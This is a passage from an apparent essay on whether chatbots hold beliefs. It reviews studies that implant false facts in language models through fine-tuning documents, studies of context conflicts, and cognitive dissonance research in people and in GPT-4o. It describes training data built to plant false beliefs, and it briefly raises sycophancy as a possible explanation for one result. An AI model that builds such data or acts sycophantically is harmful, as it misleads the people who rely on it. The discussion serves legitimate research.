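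Some researchers hope that labels can work. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes making models resistant to misinformation by including falsehoods as 5 to 10 per cent of their fine-tuning text, each marked as false and paired with a correction. The corrections give the model true sentences to learn, whereas Slocum's warnings only tell it to distrust the sentences that follow.

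### Learning which source to trust

A model can also learn that some labels matter. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues invented aliases for famous people, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The definition of each alias began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. In the first stage of training, definitions with one string always agreed with the questions and answers the model also read, and definitions with the other string never did. In the second stage, the model read only new definitions, some with each string.

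Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable string. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, but it made more use of the definitions with the reliable string when answering questions. This is good evidence that making a sentence more probable is different from getting a model to treat it as true.

The effect was small, and the model also absorbed the unreliable definitions to some extent. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better with definitions carrying a third string it had never seen, a result they couldn't explain. Slocum and colleagues found that it made no real difference whether their documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Models may need many examples of a source being right or wrong before they learn to discount it.

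### Beliefs that no sentence stated

The experiments described so far gave models a claim in words. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, instead trained models on reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They took their predictions from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, whose theory underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts to events, copes with them and explains them.

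A language model wrote short replies that someone with a particular belief might give, about 340 for each of six beliefs (that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these). At most 1.2 per cent of the replies in each set contained words naming the belief. Wu and colleagues trained ten models on each set separately, then gave them a questionnaire written by clinicians, in which every item offered six replies, one for each belief. On kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, such as how the model would cope or why something had happened, the models chose the reply for the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time, up from 16.7 per cent.

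During training, the models had instructions to act as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When Wu and colleagues removed these instructions or told the models to be helpful assistants, the shift fell to between 44 and 88 per cent of its original size. So the shift wasn't confined to that one role, though the role made it larger.

It also affected what the models did. Wu and colleagues asked the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model factual questions that both could answer, and allowed both to say "I don't know". The incapable version said this 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable one. Models trained on the replies of someone who felt worthless were also less likely to state a need of their own.

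Several other predictions failed:

- Training on "unlovable" replies increased choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".
- The beliefs about being lovable or unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour.
- Models with positive beliefs were more willing to accept unfair divisions in a sharing task, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.
- The models' tendency to conform didn't change.
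- A belief wasn't stronger in the situations it was about, so a model trained on "incapable" replies was no more likely to show that belief in a situation about achievement.

The last failure suggests a general outlook more than a belief about one's abilities. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and they didn't test how the models react to contrary evidence.

The most relevant result for the law of automatic acceptance comes from Wu and colleagues, who also presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam. Reading that Sam feels useless gives readers no reason to think that they are useless themselves. In one Llama model, the questionnaire shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 points when they were Sam's thoughts, and 11.2 points when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. As with Slocum's warnings, these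 framings reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Neither the Cartesian nor the Spinozan theory describes this kind of learning very well, because both start with a person who understands a claim, and hardly any of the replies made a claim. Someone who grows up among anxious people may become anxious without ever hearing that the world is dangerous. This kind of learning seems more like that than like a student reading about twyrins.

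### Is training ballistic?

The results don't fit ballistic acquisition in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense, in which a belief forms once someone has understood a proposition. An update during training is automatic, because the model doesn't decide to make it. A single update could also be called ballistic in a different sense, because the model can't interrupt it.

Models rarely accept a false claim after reading it once. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before a model favoured one. If they had stopped after 500, the model would usually have kept its old answer, although it could have understood the claim from the first document. Ending training early can therefore prevent acceptance, which would be impossible if acceptance were ballistic, meaning unstoppable once begun.

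Understanding doesn't seem to be the trigger either. Training updates the weights in the same way even when the network is untrained and can't yet make sense of any sentence. When a model does understand the text, whether it later asserts the claim depends on how plausible the claim was, whether the text was part of a pretence and, to a lesser extent, whether its source had been reliable. Training resembles ballistic acceptance mainly in that a model often ends up asserting claims that were marked as false in its training texts.

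### False claims in a conversation

A chatbot can't skip a message in its context window, because the network processes every token there. Reading is therefore automatic, but how the model uses what it has read is a separate question. Researchers study this by putting a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", before a question that the model can answer from its weights.

Early results suggested that models often stick to what they have stored. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues in which models failed to replace memorised facts with contradictory ones from the context. But in a later study by Xie and colleagues, models followed the false text 96 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the difference to the texts, because Longpre's team had made their passages incoherent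 by swapping one name for another, while Xie's were fluent. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models relied more on their stored knowledge when a passage was less plausible.

We would expect that pattern from a system that weighs a claim before using it, although a Spinozan could reply that the model accepts every claim and then quickly rejects the implausible ones. It is also unclear whether following a passage amounts to accepting it. Students in a reading test answer from the passage even when they know it is wrong, and a chatbot may do the same. A passage can even displace a correct answer without offering another. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, who put irrelevant text before questions that six models could otherwise answer. An example would be a passage on medieval poetry before a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*.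 The models failed to give their usual answer in over 60 per cent of cases.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to distinguish accepting a false fact from merely going along with it. They put false facts inside a special tag in Qwen3-8B's prompt and counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. This happened 9 per cent of the time on simple questions. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always cited the prompt as its source, as a person might when answering for the sake of argument.

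They also looked at the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't, and Sutradhar and Roger found much the same when the model was only reading the prompt. If the lens is reliable, the model registered the claim as false before it started its reply. This is the best evidence here against automatic acceptance in conversation, but it isn't conclusive. Slocum and colleagues gave Llama a false claim in a carefully written, persuasive prompt, and their truth probes mostly classified the claim as true. The models, prompts and instruments all differed, so either result might depend on those details.

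Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each with its own fact in the tag. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts in the tag 86 per cent of the time without citing the prompt, and the lens no longer showed signs that the model was treating them as false. The model gave up these beliefs under challenge more easily than ones implanted directly in the weights. Still, the training had given it something quite like a Spinozan response to one kind of text. The Spinozan theory says this response is part of how the human mind works, whereas here the developers added it by fine-tuning and could presumably have left it out.

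### Ignoring a source takes more than knowing that it is bad

Even models that can recognise a bad source don't always disregard it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable source and an unreliable one, told them to ignore the unreliable one, and asked for a summary. When the unreliable source was fan fiction, it influenced 7 to 25 per cent of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on which reliable source it was paired with, and 49 to 56 per cent of those by OpenAI's o3. o3 was a strong reasoning model at the time, though newer models may do better.

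*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar failure in six models across more than a million trials. The models reliably spotted made-up statistics presented alone but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Sometimes a model's reasoning pointed out the problem, but the model still endorsed the source.

These results look a lot like those of the prison-sentence experiments, and again either failed rejection or meta-cognitive myopia could explain them. Myopia fits better when a model has just written that the statistics are suspicious, since it has already rejected the claim and the claim still affects its answer.

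Spinozans expect rejecting a claim to take more work than accepting it, but it isn't obvious what that extra work would be in a language model. The network sends each token through the same number of layers whether the claim is true or false, so a single pass takes no longer for a false claim. The extra work would have to happen in later layers of the pass or in additional written reasoning.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) offers slight evidence of a later stage. It compared a version of GPT2-XL trained on conflicting facts with one trained on consistent facts. The two versions' confidence in their answers rose at the same rate through the middle layers and diverged only at layer 40 of 48. But the conflict was between two stored facts, not between a stored fact and a user's statement. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research which found that the parts of a network that favour either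 the context or stored knowledge can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. It may therefore be hard to find a single component responsible for rejection.

A direct test could copy Gilbert's interruption method. An experimenter would give a reasoning model new claims labelled true or false, then cut its reasoning short at different points. Spinozans would expect this to harm only its answers about the false claims.

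## What happens in people when a belief is contradicted

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take their two laws about discomfort from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the social psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957. Between them, these laws make three separate claims:

- Contradiction feels bad.
- The bad feeling makes people change something, such as the belief, its importance to them or their opinion of the speaker.
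- They make whichever change is easiest, even if the evidence supports a different one.

A person could fit the earlier claims but not the later ones. A man who hears that his favourite restaurant has failed a hygiene inspection may feel bad about it, yet stop eating there only because he trusts the inspectors. Or the feeling may drive him to read the whole report before he decides, which is both more work and more rational than ignoring it.

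### Surprise and ordinary learning

Surprise is a reaction to something unexpected, and it can be pleasant. A woman who comes home to a surprise party learns that her belief about the evening was false, and she is delighted. Dissonance is unpleasant by definition, and it needn't involve anything unexpected. A smoker can feel uneasy about the warning on a cigarette packet even though they knew it would be there.

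It is harder to distinguish dissonance from ordinary learning. When a stranger tells Ana that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, she may decide that he is a fool or a joker, and this looks like an easy way out. But it may also be the right conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stranger in ten is a joker, that jokers name the wrong capital half the time, and that sincere strangers do so one time in a hundred. If Ana is certain about Madrid, the probability that this stranger is joking is:

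(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

Before he spoke, it was 0.10. Ana should now think much worse of him, and she can do so without feeling any discomfort. So people who dismiss a speaker may simply be responding sensibly to what they know.

To show that people choose the easiest response to a contradiction, an experimenter has to produce a change of mind that the evidence can't explain. Experimenters usually do this by varying something that seems irrelevant to whether the belief is true, such as how much money a person receives.

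### A lie for one dollar

In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. They then asked some of the students to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun, and paid them either $1 or $20 for doing so. Afterwards, each student rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. There were 20 students in each group:

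| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told the lie for $1 | +1.35 |
| Told the lie for $20 | −0.05 |
| Told no lie | −0.45 |

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the result to how the students saw themselves. Twenty dollars was a lot of money in 1959, so a student who received it had a good reason to lie. A student who received one dollar had lied to a stranger for almost nothing, which suggested he was a bad person. He avoided this conclusion by deciding the tasks had been fun, which meant he hadn't lied. Psychologists who thought rewards strengthen attitudes would have expected the $20 group to like the tasks most.

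In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a less emotional explanation, which he called self-perception. Bem argued that people are sometimes unsure of their own attitudes and infer them from what they do. A student who remembers calling the tasks fun for only a dollar concludes that he must have quite liked them. The payment is relevant evidence on this account, because a student who was paid $20 may have said it for the money. Festinger and Carlsmith's results fit both explanations, since the students' ratings didn't measure discomfort.

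### Looking for the discomfort

In two experiments published in 1994, Andrew Elliot and Patricia Devine measured the discomfort people feel when they argue against their own opinions. Students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees, which most students oppose, and reported their feelings and opinions. Those who had freely agreed to write felt uncomfortable, and their discomfort was lower after they had changed their attitude, as we would expect if changing one's mind brings relief. But the experiments were small, with 40 participants in groups of 10 and 72 in groups of 24. And even if the discomfort faded after students changed their attitude, it may not have caused the change.

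Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper had looked for the cause more directly in 1974. They gave people a harmless pill before the essay and told some of them that it would make them tense. These people could blame their tension on the pill, and unlike the others, they didn't change their attitudes. This is a clever test of whether the bad feeling drives the change, because the essay was the same and only the apparent source of the feeling differed. A self-perception theorist would struggle to explain why the pill mattered. But Zanna and Cooper divided 70 people among seven groups, so each comparison depended on about 20 people.

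Linda Simon and colleagues reported in 1995 that people who were given a chance to play down the importance of the issue did so, and then kept their original attitude. Again, the groups had only about ten people each. If this result is reliable, changing a belief is one of several ways to relieve the same discomfort.

### What the defence protects

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that most dissonance comes from a clash with one of three beliefs that almost everybody has about themselves: that they are good, that they are smart, and that they are reliable and consistent. Mandelbaum developed this idea in *Troubles with Bayesianism* (2019), where he describes a "psychological immune system" that protects people's self-image much as the body's immune system protects them from infection.

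According to the proposal described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people will manipulate evidence to save the beliefs they most identify with, whatever the evidence is. The encyclopedia adds that such defences and rational updating may be two different ways that beliefs change. A surgeon who learns that Canberra, not Sydney, is the capital of Australia will probably just accept it. But a study suggesting that her favourite operation harms patients threatens her belief that she is good at her job and helps people by doing it, so she may search the study for flaws that she would have overlooked in one she liked.

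Claude Steele and Thomas Liu found some support for this in 1983. People who had first affirmed a value important to them changed their attitudes less after writing an essay against their own views. This makes sense if people change their attitudes to feel like decent people, since affirming a value is another way to do that. The result fits less well with the idea that they are trying to remove the contradiction, because affirming a love of art, for example, does nothing to reconcile an essay about tuition fees with one's opinion of them. But one of the experiments had only six people in each of its four groups, which is far too few to settle anything.

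The immune system also creates a problem for the theory of belief it is supposed to support. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's law, people feel discomfort whenever they meet evidence against what they believe. If the immune system responds only to threats to self-image, the law is false of Ana's belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain. That is a clear case of belief, but her self-respect doesn't depend on it.

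A psychofunctionalist could answer that Ana would feel stupid if she were wrong about something so basic. That may be true, but then the strength of her reaction depends mainly on how much she cares about being clever. Another answer is that contradicting any belief would cause discomfort if the belief mattered enough to the person's self-image. But the same is true of hopes, so this law can't help distinguish beliefs from hopes. A novelist who hopes her book is good will suffer when she reads a bad review, whether or not she ever believed it was good.

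### Choosing an album

Jack Brehm published another classic experiment in 1956. A person ranks a set of items, such as 12 albums. The experimenter offers a choice between two that the person ranked close together, say sixth and seventh, and the person takes one home. When the person ranks the items again, the chosen one tends to move up and the rejected one down. According to dissonance theory, thinking about the good points of the rejected item is uncomfortable, so people talk themselves into liking it less.

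In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the rankings could move apart even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that 100 people put album A sixth and album B seventh. Rankings are imprecise, so imagine that each person's settled taste would put one of these albums fifth and the other eighth. For 60 people the better-liked album is A, and for 40 it is B. They all take home the one they really prefer, and their second ranking matches their settled taste exactly. The average positions are then:

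| | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The album the person chose | 6.4 | 5 |
| The album the person rejected | 6.6 | 8 |

The gap has grown from 0.2 places to 3, although everyone's taste stayed the same. It was small at first only because the experimenter picked two albums that were side by side in the first ranking. The choice and the second ranking then both showed which album the person liked better.

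Chen and Risen proposed a control group in which people rank the items twice before choosing. A choice can't affect earlier rankings, so any change between the two rankings in this group has another cause. They found changes there too, which means that decades of experiments had overestimated the effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled later experiments that had removed the problem and still found that choosing had a moderate influence on what people liked.

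The same objection applies to a well-known 2001 study by Matthew Lieberman and colleagues. They ran a free-choice experiment with amnesic patients and found that the patients' preferences shifted even though they couldn't consciously remember what they had just chosen. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that the shift was even larger than in other people, and that among people with normal memory, only those who forget their first ranking show the shift. They conclude that dissonance works unconsciously. If true, this would be important, because people can't deliberately make excuses for a choice they don't remember.

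But forgetting would produce this pattern even without dissonance. Someone who remembers putting an album sixth can put it sixth again, which hides how imprecise the first ranking was, but a person who has forgotten has to judge the albums afresh, and the rankings will then drift apart as they do in the table. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to test patients who rank everything twice before they choose.

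Even a reliable free-choice effect would be only indirect evidence about belief. A person who comes to like an album more hasn't necessarily changed her view of any fact. She also hasn't ignored any evidence, because there is no evidence about which album she ought to enjoy.

### Thirty-nine laboratories

After Festinger and Carlsmith, researchers mostly stopped varying the payment. Instead, they asked people to write an essay against their own views and varied whether they felt free to refuse. Those who felt free couldn't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance. According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, researchers came to regard choice as necessary for dissonance, partly because it helped separate dissonance from rival explanations.

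Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which compared groups of ten people and found an effect of d = 2.40. In social psychology, d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations, is typically about 0.4. Vaidis and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most exciting result.

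In nearly every laboratory, the topic was an increase in tuition fees. Most students gave their opinion of it on a nine-point scale at least a week beforehand. In the laboratory, they learned that a university committee was collecting arguments and would use them to make its decision. Some students had to write arguments for the increase. Others wrote such arguments after an experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to consider. All three groups then gave their opinion of the increase again and reported how they had felt while writing.

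| | For the increase, free to refuse | For the increase, told to write | Neutral topic, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Change in support for the increase | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Uncomfortable (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Conflicted (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer to refuse, but it made no detectable difference to their opinions. The effect of choice on attitude change was d = 0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11), so any true effect is probably tiny.

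Students who wrote in favour of the increase became more favourable to it than those who wrote on the neutral topic (d = 0.31). The neutral-topic students also became slightly more favourable, so about half of the movement in the other groups was probably not caused by arguing against their own views. The average student had started near the bottom of the scale, which left much more room to go up than down.

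Vaidis and colleagues note that the remaining effect fits Festinger's original theory, which was about inconsistency and gave choice a less central role. It also fits self-persuasion. A student who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may find some of them convincing, for example that the money could pay for smaller classes. On this explanation, she changed her mind because she considered new arguments, which is close to ordinary learning.

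The reports of discomfort don't show that discomfort caused the change in attitude. They seem to favour dissonance, because people can persuade themselves without feeling bad, but a student might feel uncomfortable and also persuade herself without one causing the other. The replicators therefore checked whether discomfort could account for the change. If it did, the difference between the two kinds of essay should have shrunk once they allowed for each student's discomfort. It grew from 0.46 points to 0.51 when they allowed for discomfort, and to 0.63 when they allowed for feeling conflicted. The students who felt worst about arguing for higher fees also ended up liking the increase least.

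This is some evidence against the claim that the bad feeling drives the change, but doesn't refute it. The students reported their feelings after giving their opinions, so those who had changed their minds might already have felt relieved and remembered the writing as less unpleasant than it was. Students who strongly opposed the increase might also have felt worse than others and been less likely to change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues planned this analysis only after seeing the main results, and they warn that they hadn't designed the study to examine the role of feelings.

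### The defence of dissonance theory

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones replied that the students who were told to write still felt fairly free, averaging 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9. If both groups felt free enough to experience dissonance, both would change their attitudes, and comparing them would show nothing. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) answer that nine earlier studies reported even higher ratings in their low-choice groups, and that the researchers who ran those studies interpreted all nine as support for the theory.

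Another group of critics reanalysed the data by how free each student felt, regardless of what the experimenter had said. Among students who wrote for the increase, those who felt freer changed their opinions more, as dissonance theorists would expect. But this is only a correlation, and students with firm opinions may have felt less free to write against them and been less willing to change them. The critics also found the opposite relationship among students given the neutral topic, and Sleegers and colleagues point out that dissonance theory doesn't explain that.

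The remaining objections are about details of the procedure. Students may have blamed their unease on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, as Zanna and Cooper's participants blamed the pill. The essays may have been too long, or the short task before them may have made the issue seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if students had blamed their discomfort on something else, the essay shouldn't have changed their opinions either. And if a brief task beforehand can eliminate dissonance, we should hardly ever see it in daily life, where people have nearly always just been doing something. Harmon-Jones and colleagues continue the argument in *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods* (2025) and recommend ways to improve laboratory experiments.

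These replies are less persuasive because the older evidence is weak. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier studies of this kind and found an average of about 17 people per group. None of the studies was preregistered. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of typical size (d = 0.43). With 17, the chance is about one in four. If the true effect were that size, most of these studies should have failed to detect it, yet most of the published ones report success. Either dissonance effects are unusually large, which seems unlikely given the replication, or many unsuccessful studies were never published.

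Sleegers and colleagues tested only one kind of experiment and don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, which they complain is too vague to be easily disproved. If a student's opinion doesn't change, a dissonance theorist can say that she relieved her discomfort in another way, perhaps by telling herself that tuition fees don't matter much. For the same reason, the claim that people take the easiest route has very little content unless psychologists can predict which one they will take. Simon's experiments were an attempt to do this, and they deserve repeating with larger groups.

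### The flood that didn't come

The experiments so far asked people to lie, write or choose, but none gave them strong evidence that something they believed was false. To understand how people respond to such evidence, psychologists have long relied on *When Prophecy Fails*, the book that Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter published in 1956. A Chicago woman named Dorothy Martin had predicted that a great flood would come in December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The researchers and their hired observers joined the group. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the believers became more convinced and began trying to recruit others.

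Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite the book for a law of polarisation, under which a person who believes something extremely strongly will believe it even more strongly after meeting evidence against it. In their example, a woman has told all her friends and family about a wonderful cult. When she receives undeniable proof of its failings, she thinks harder about its good qualities, and her belief gets stronger.

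In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) argues that the book reported the opposite of what happened. By Kelly's account, Martin recanted, her group dissolved, and the attempts to win converts stopped. Kelly, an independent scholar, had access to Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, which became available in early 2025. According to the news site The Debrief, Kelly also used periodicals of the time and traced the later lives of the people involved.

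The papers also suggest that the researchers interfered with the group they were studying. An article excerpted on Bunk, a history website, describes evidence of manipulation by the researchers and their observers. Riecken quickly gained such high status among the believers that they called him "Brother Henry". Some members may still have become more devoted, but a respected newcomer who seemed to believe might have encouraged followers whose faith was failing. The book's readers would then have mistaken his influence for an effect of the failed prophecy.

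In an online discussion of *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, one reader defended the theory by arguing that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team are a better example of dissonance than the cult was. They saw their own prediction fail, the reader argued, and responded by promoting their theory even more energetically. But ambition would explain their behaviour at least as well, because they had a book to publish, and nobody knows whether their private confidence in the theory went up or down.

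The case was never strong evidence for a general law, because it involved one small group and no comparison group. If Kelly's account is correct, the case is evidence against the law, since the members were extremely committed and most of them gave up their belief. At the least, psychologists can no longer cite the book as a clear example of people believing more after being proved wrong.

Researchers have also looked for polarisation in ordinary political opinions, where they call it the backfire effect. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives became more confident that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of that claim. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), using five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, many of them highly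 partisan. Participants read a false or misleading claim by a politician, and some also read a correction, but none of the corrections backfired.

A defender of polarisation could point out that Wood and Porter's survey participants had much less at stake than a woman who has left her job to wait for a flying saucer. But the main evidence about people like her was the story of Martin's followers. The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* suggests looking for dissonance in other groups with a lot at stake, such as young men in military service or fraternity members who have gone through a humiliating initiation. Studying these groups would be a better test than another experiment with essays about tuition fees, although results from fraternities could be skewed because the members who hated the initiation may have left.

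### How much of the two laws survives

The claim that contradiction feels bad has the best support, but Vaidis and colleagues found a milder effect than the law describes. Students who argued against their own opinion felt a little more uncomfortable and noticeably more conflicted than others. They had seen no new evidence that they were wrong. They also thought a committee would read their arguments and might raise their fees, which would make many students uneasy whatever they believed.

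The claim that this feeling drives the change depends on small experiments from the 1970s to the 1990s, and the one large study found no sign of it, so it remains an open question. The claim that people take the easiest route has the weakest support. Its most dramatic form is polarisation, but the main example no longer supports it and neither does a large test. Its milder forms are often hard to distinguish from sensible inference. Choosing an album does seem to make people like it more, which suggests that people don't always follow the evidence, but this doesn't establish a general law about how they revise their beliefs.

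This is a problem for a theory that defines belief by its laws. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could drop the laws about discomfort or make them optional, but these laws did more than the others to set belief apart. Repetition, for example, also strengthens a person's memory of a tune, which isn't a belief, and use makes a telephone number easier to recall.

They could instead keep a weaker law, such as that people feel conflicted when they argue against what they believe. This would separate believing from imagining, because a novelist can argue for a character's opinions without feeling conflicted. But it may not separate believing from wanting. The students in the replication believed that higher fees were a bad idea, but they also didn't want to pay them, and either attitude could have made the essay unpleasant to write. To find out which did, psychologists would have to repeat the experiment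 with a belief nobody has reason to care about, such as the belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

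## What happens in chatbots when a claim is contradicted

The sceptic's second premise is that no state of any chatbot has enough of the human belief profile. In 2025, five researchers published an apparent counterexample. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the essay-writing test that psychologists use to study dissonance in people. Its opinion of Vladimir Putin moved towards the position of the essay it had just written, and moved further if the researchers had told it that it could choose which essay to write.

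### Essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) first held 150 conversations with GPT-4o, 50 for each of three essays: one in favour of Putin, one against him, and one about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose whether to write for or against Putin, but that they already had more essays of one kind, so the other kind would be more useful. Psychologists often give people the same instruction because it nudges them towards the essay the experimenter needs while leaving them feeling free to choose.

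The researchers then told the model that it was starting an unrelated task and should ignore the essay and give its true view of Putin. It rated his leadership, his impact on Russia, his handling of the economy and his vision on seven-point scales. They combined these ratings into one score, measured in standard deviations from the average over all the conversations. The score averaged 1.04 after an essay for Putin, 0.00 after the essay on statistics and −1.03 after an essay against him.

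A second study, with 900 conversations, added the comparison that matters most for dissonance. In half of the conversations the researchers offered a choice, as before, and in the other half they simply ordered the model to write a particular essay:

| Essay | Average score when ordered | Average score when offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| About statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
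| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with writing an essay on statistics, writing one in favour of Putin raised the score by 0.95 when the model was ordered to write it and by 1.24 when it had a choice. Writing an essay against him lowered the score by 0.81 and 1.09, respectively. Offering a choice made the shift about a third larger in both directions, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for essays in favour, p = 0.005 for essays against), but about three quarters of the shift occurred without a choice.

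These changes are large. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that after choosing to praise Putin, the model rated his leadership 1.5 points higher on the original scale than after choosing to criticise him, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. The researchers found the same pattern with essays about Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt.

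Lehr and colleagues add that the effects are far larger than those in experiments on people, with a d of 4.18 between the two kinds of chosen essay. That comparison is misleading, because d divides a difference by how much individual ratings vary, and people's ratings of Putin vary much more than those from copies of one model. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, a shift of 1 point would give a d of 0.5. If a chatbot's ratings over many runs had a standard deviation of half a point, the same shift would give a d of 2.

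### What the offer of a choice rules out

A mundane explanation for the first study's results is that the tone of the essay may have carried over into the ratings. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect. Lehr told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that he had expected to find only this effect. His team nearly left out the offer of a choice because it seemed too far-fetched to matter.

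If the essay's tone were the whole explanation, giving the model a choice should have made no difference, provided that its essays were equally good either way. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. But the essays weren't identical, and an overall rating can miss details. For example, if the model wrote more about the economy when it had a choice, that could have affected its later rating of Putin's economic record.

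A friendlier prompt might also have made the model more generous to everyone. The table shows a small sign of this, since the offer of a choice raised Putin's score slightly even after the essay on statistics. But generosity can't explain why the model became harsher after choosing to criticise him. Sycophancy could explain both results. In the choice condition, the researchers told the model which essay would help them, and a sycophantic model might go on supplying what they seemed to want. They tried to prevent this by calling the ratings an unrelated task, but such a model may not treat them as one.

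The essays against Putin are also hard to explain with dissonance theory, which says that writing an essay is uncomfortable if it conflicts with what the writer thinks. If GPT-4o already had a low opinion of Putin, criticising him shouldn't have caused any conflict, yet those essays moved its ratings nearly as much as the essays in his favour. Both essays might cause slight discomfort in a model with no strong opinion, and Lehr and colleagues did expect GPT-4o to be fairly centrist. Bem's theory of self-perception fits the results more easily, because people can infer their opinions from what they have written whichever side they took. But self-perception doesn't involve discomfort, so this explanation wouldn't show that the model follows the psychofunctional laws about discomfort.

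The comparison with people is awkward too, because the effect of choice almost vanished when 39 laboratories tried to replicate it with students. GPT-4o therefore matched the textbook account of how people behave rather than the students' actual behavior. We would expect this if the model had learned the pattern from descriptions of dissonance experiments, which use nearly the same instructions as the ones it was given. Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of Lehr's co-authors, disputes that replication. If he is right, the model may resemble people after all.

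Lehr and colleagues think the model has "some functional analog" of a human sense of self, because choosing can make a difference only to something that keeps track of what it chose. But they say the effect is most likely a kind of mimicry, and they don't claim that GPT-4o is conscious. A psychofunctionalist would ask whether a single state in the model both produces the mimicry and plays the role of dissonance. The experiment measured only ratings, so it can't show whether such a state exists.

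### Who wrote the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argued that the model's ratings can follow an essay it didn't write. They repeated the first Putin study in the ordinary chat window, through the interface that programmers use, and with the whole exchange pasted into a single message. In all three versions, the ratings followed the essay whether the model had written it or the user had supplied it.

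This is good evidence that most of the shift has nothing to do with dissonance, since that unease is supposed to come from having written the essay, and here somebody else wrote it. But it doesn't explain the rest of the shift. Cummins and colleagues didn't vary whether the model had a choice, so their experiment can't explain why choice made the shift a third larger. The model might also shift more after an essay it wrote itself, even if an essay by any author has some effect.

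They also object to treating the context window as a rival explanation. Everything a model writes depends on what is in its context window, they say, so any effect in a chatbot is a context window effect. This doesn't count against dissonance, because everything Ana does depends on her neurons and she can still feel uneasy about a lie. A functionalist needs to know which parts of the text affect the model, and whether they do so through a state with the right role.

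Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had only ever said GPT-4o mimics dissonance. They offered new data that, in their view, invalidate their critics' evidence.

Part of this disagreement is whether a model treats its own words differently from those of others. Cummins and colleagues say it doesn't meaningfully distinguish them, because all the text goes into the same context window. But an experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models sometimes do distinguish them.

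### Too stubborn and too easily swayed

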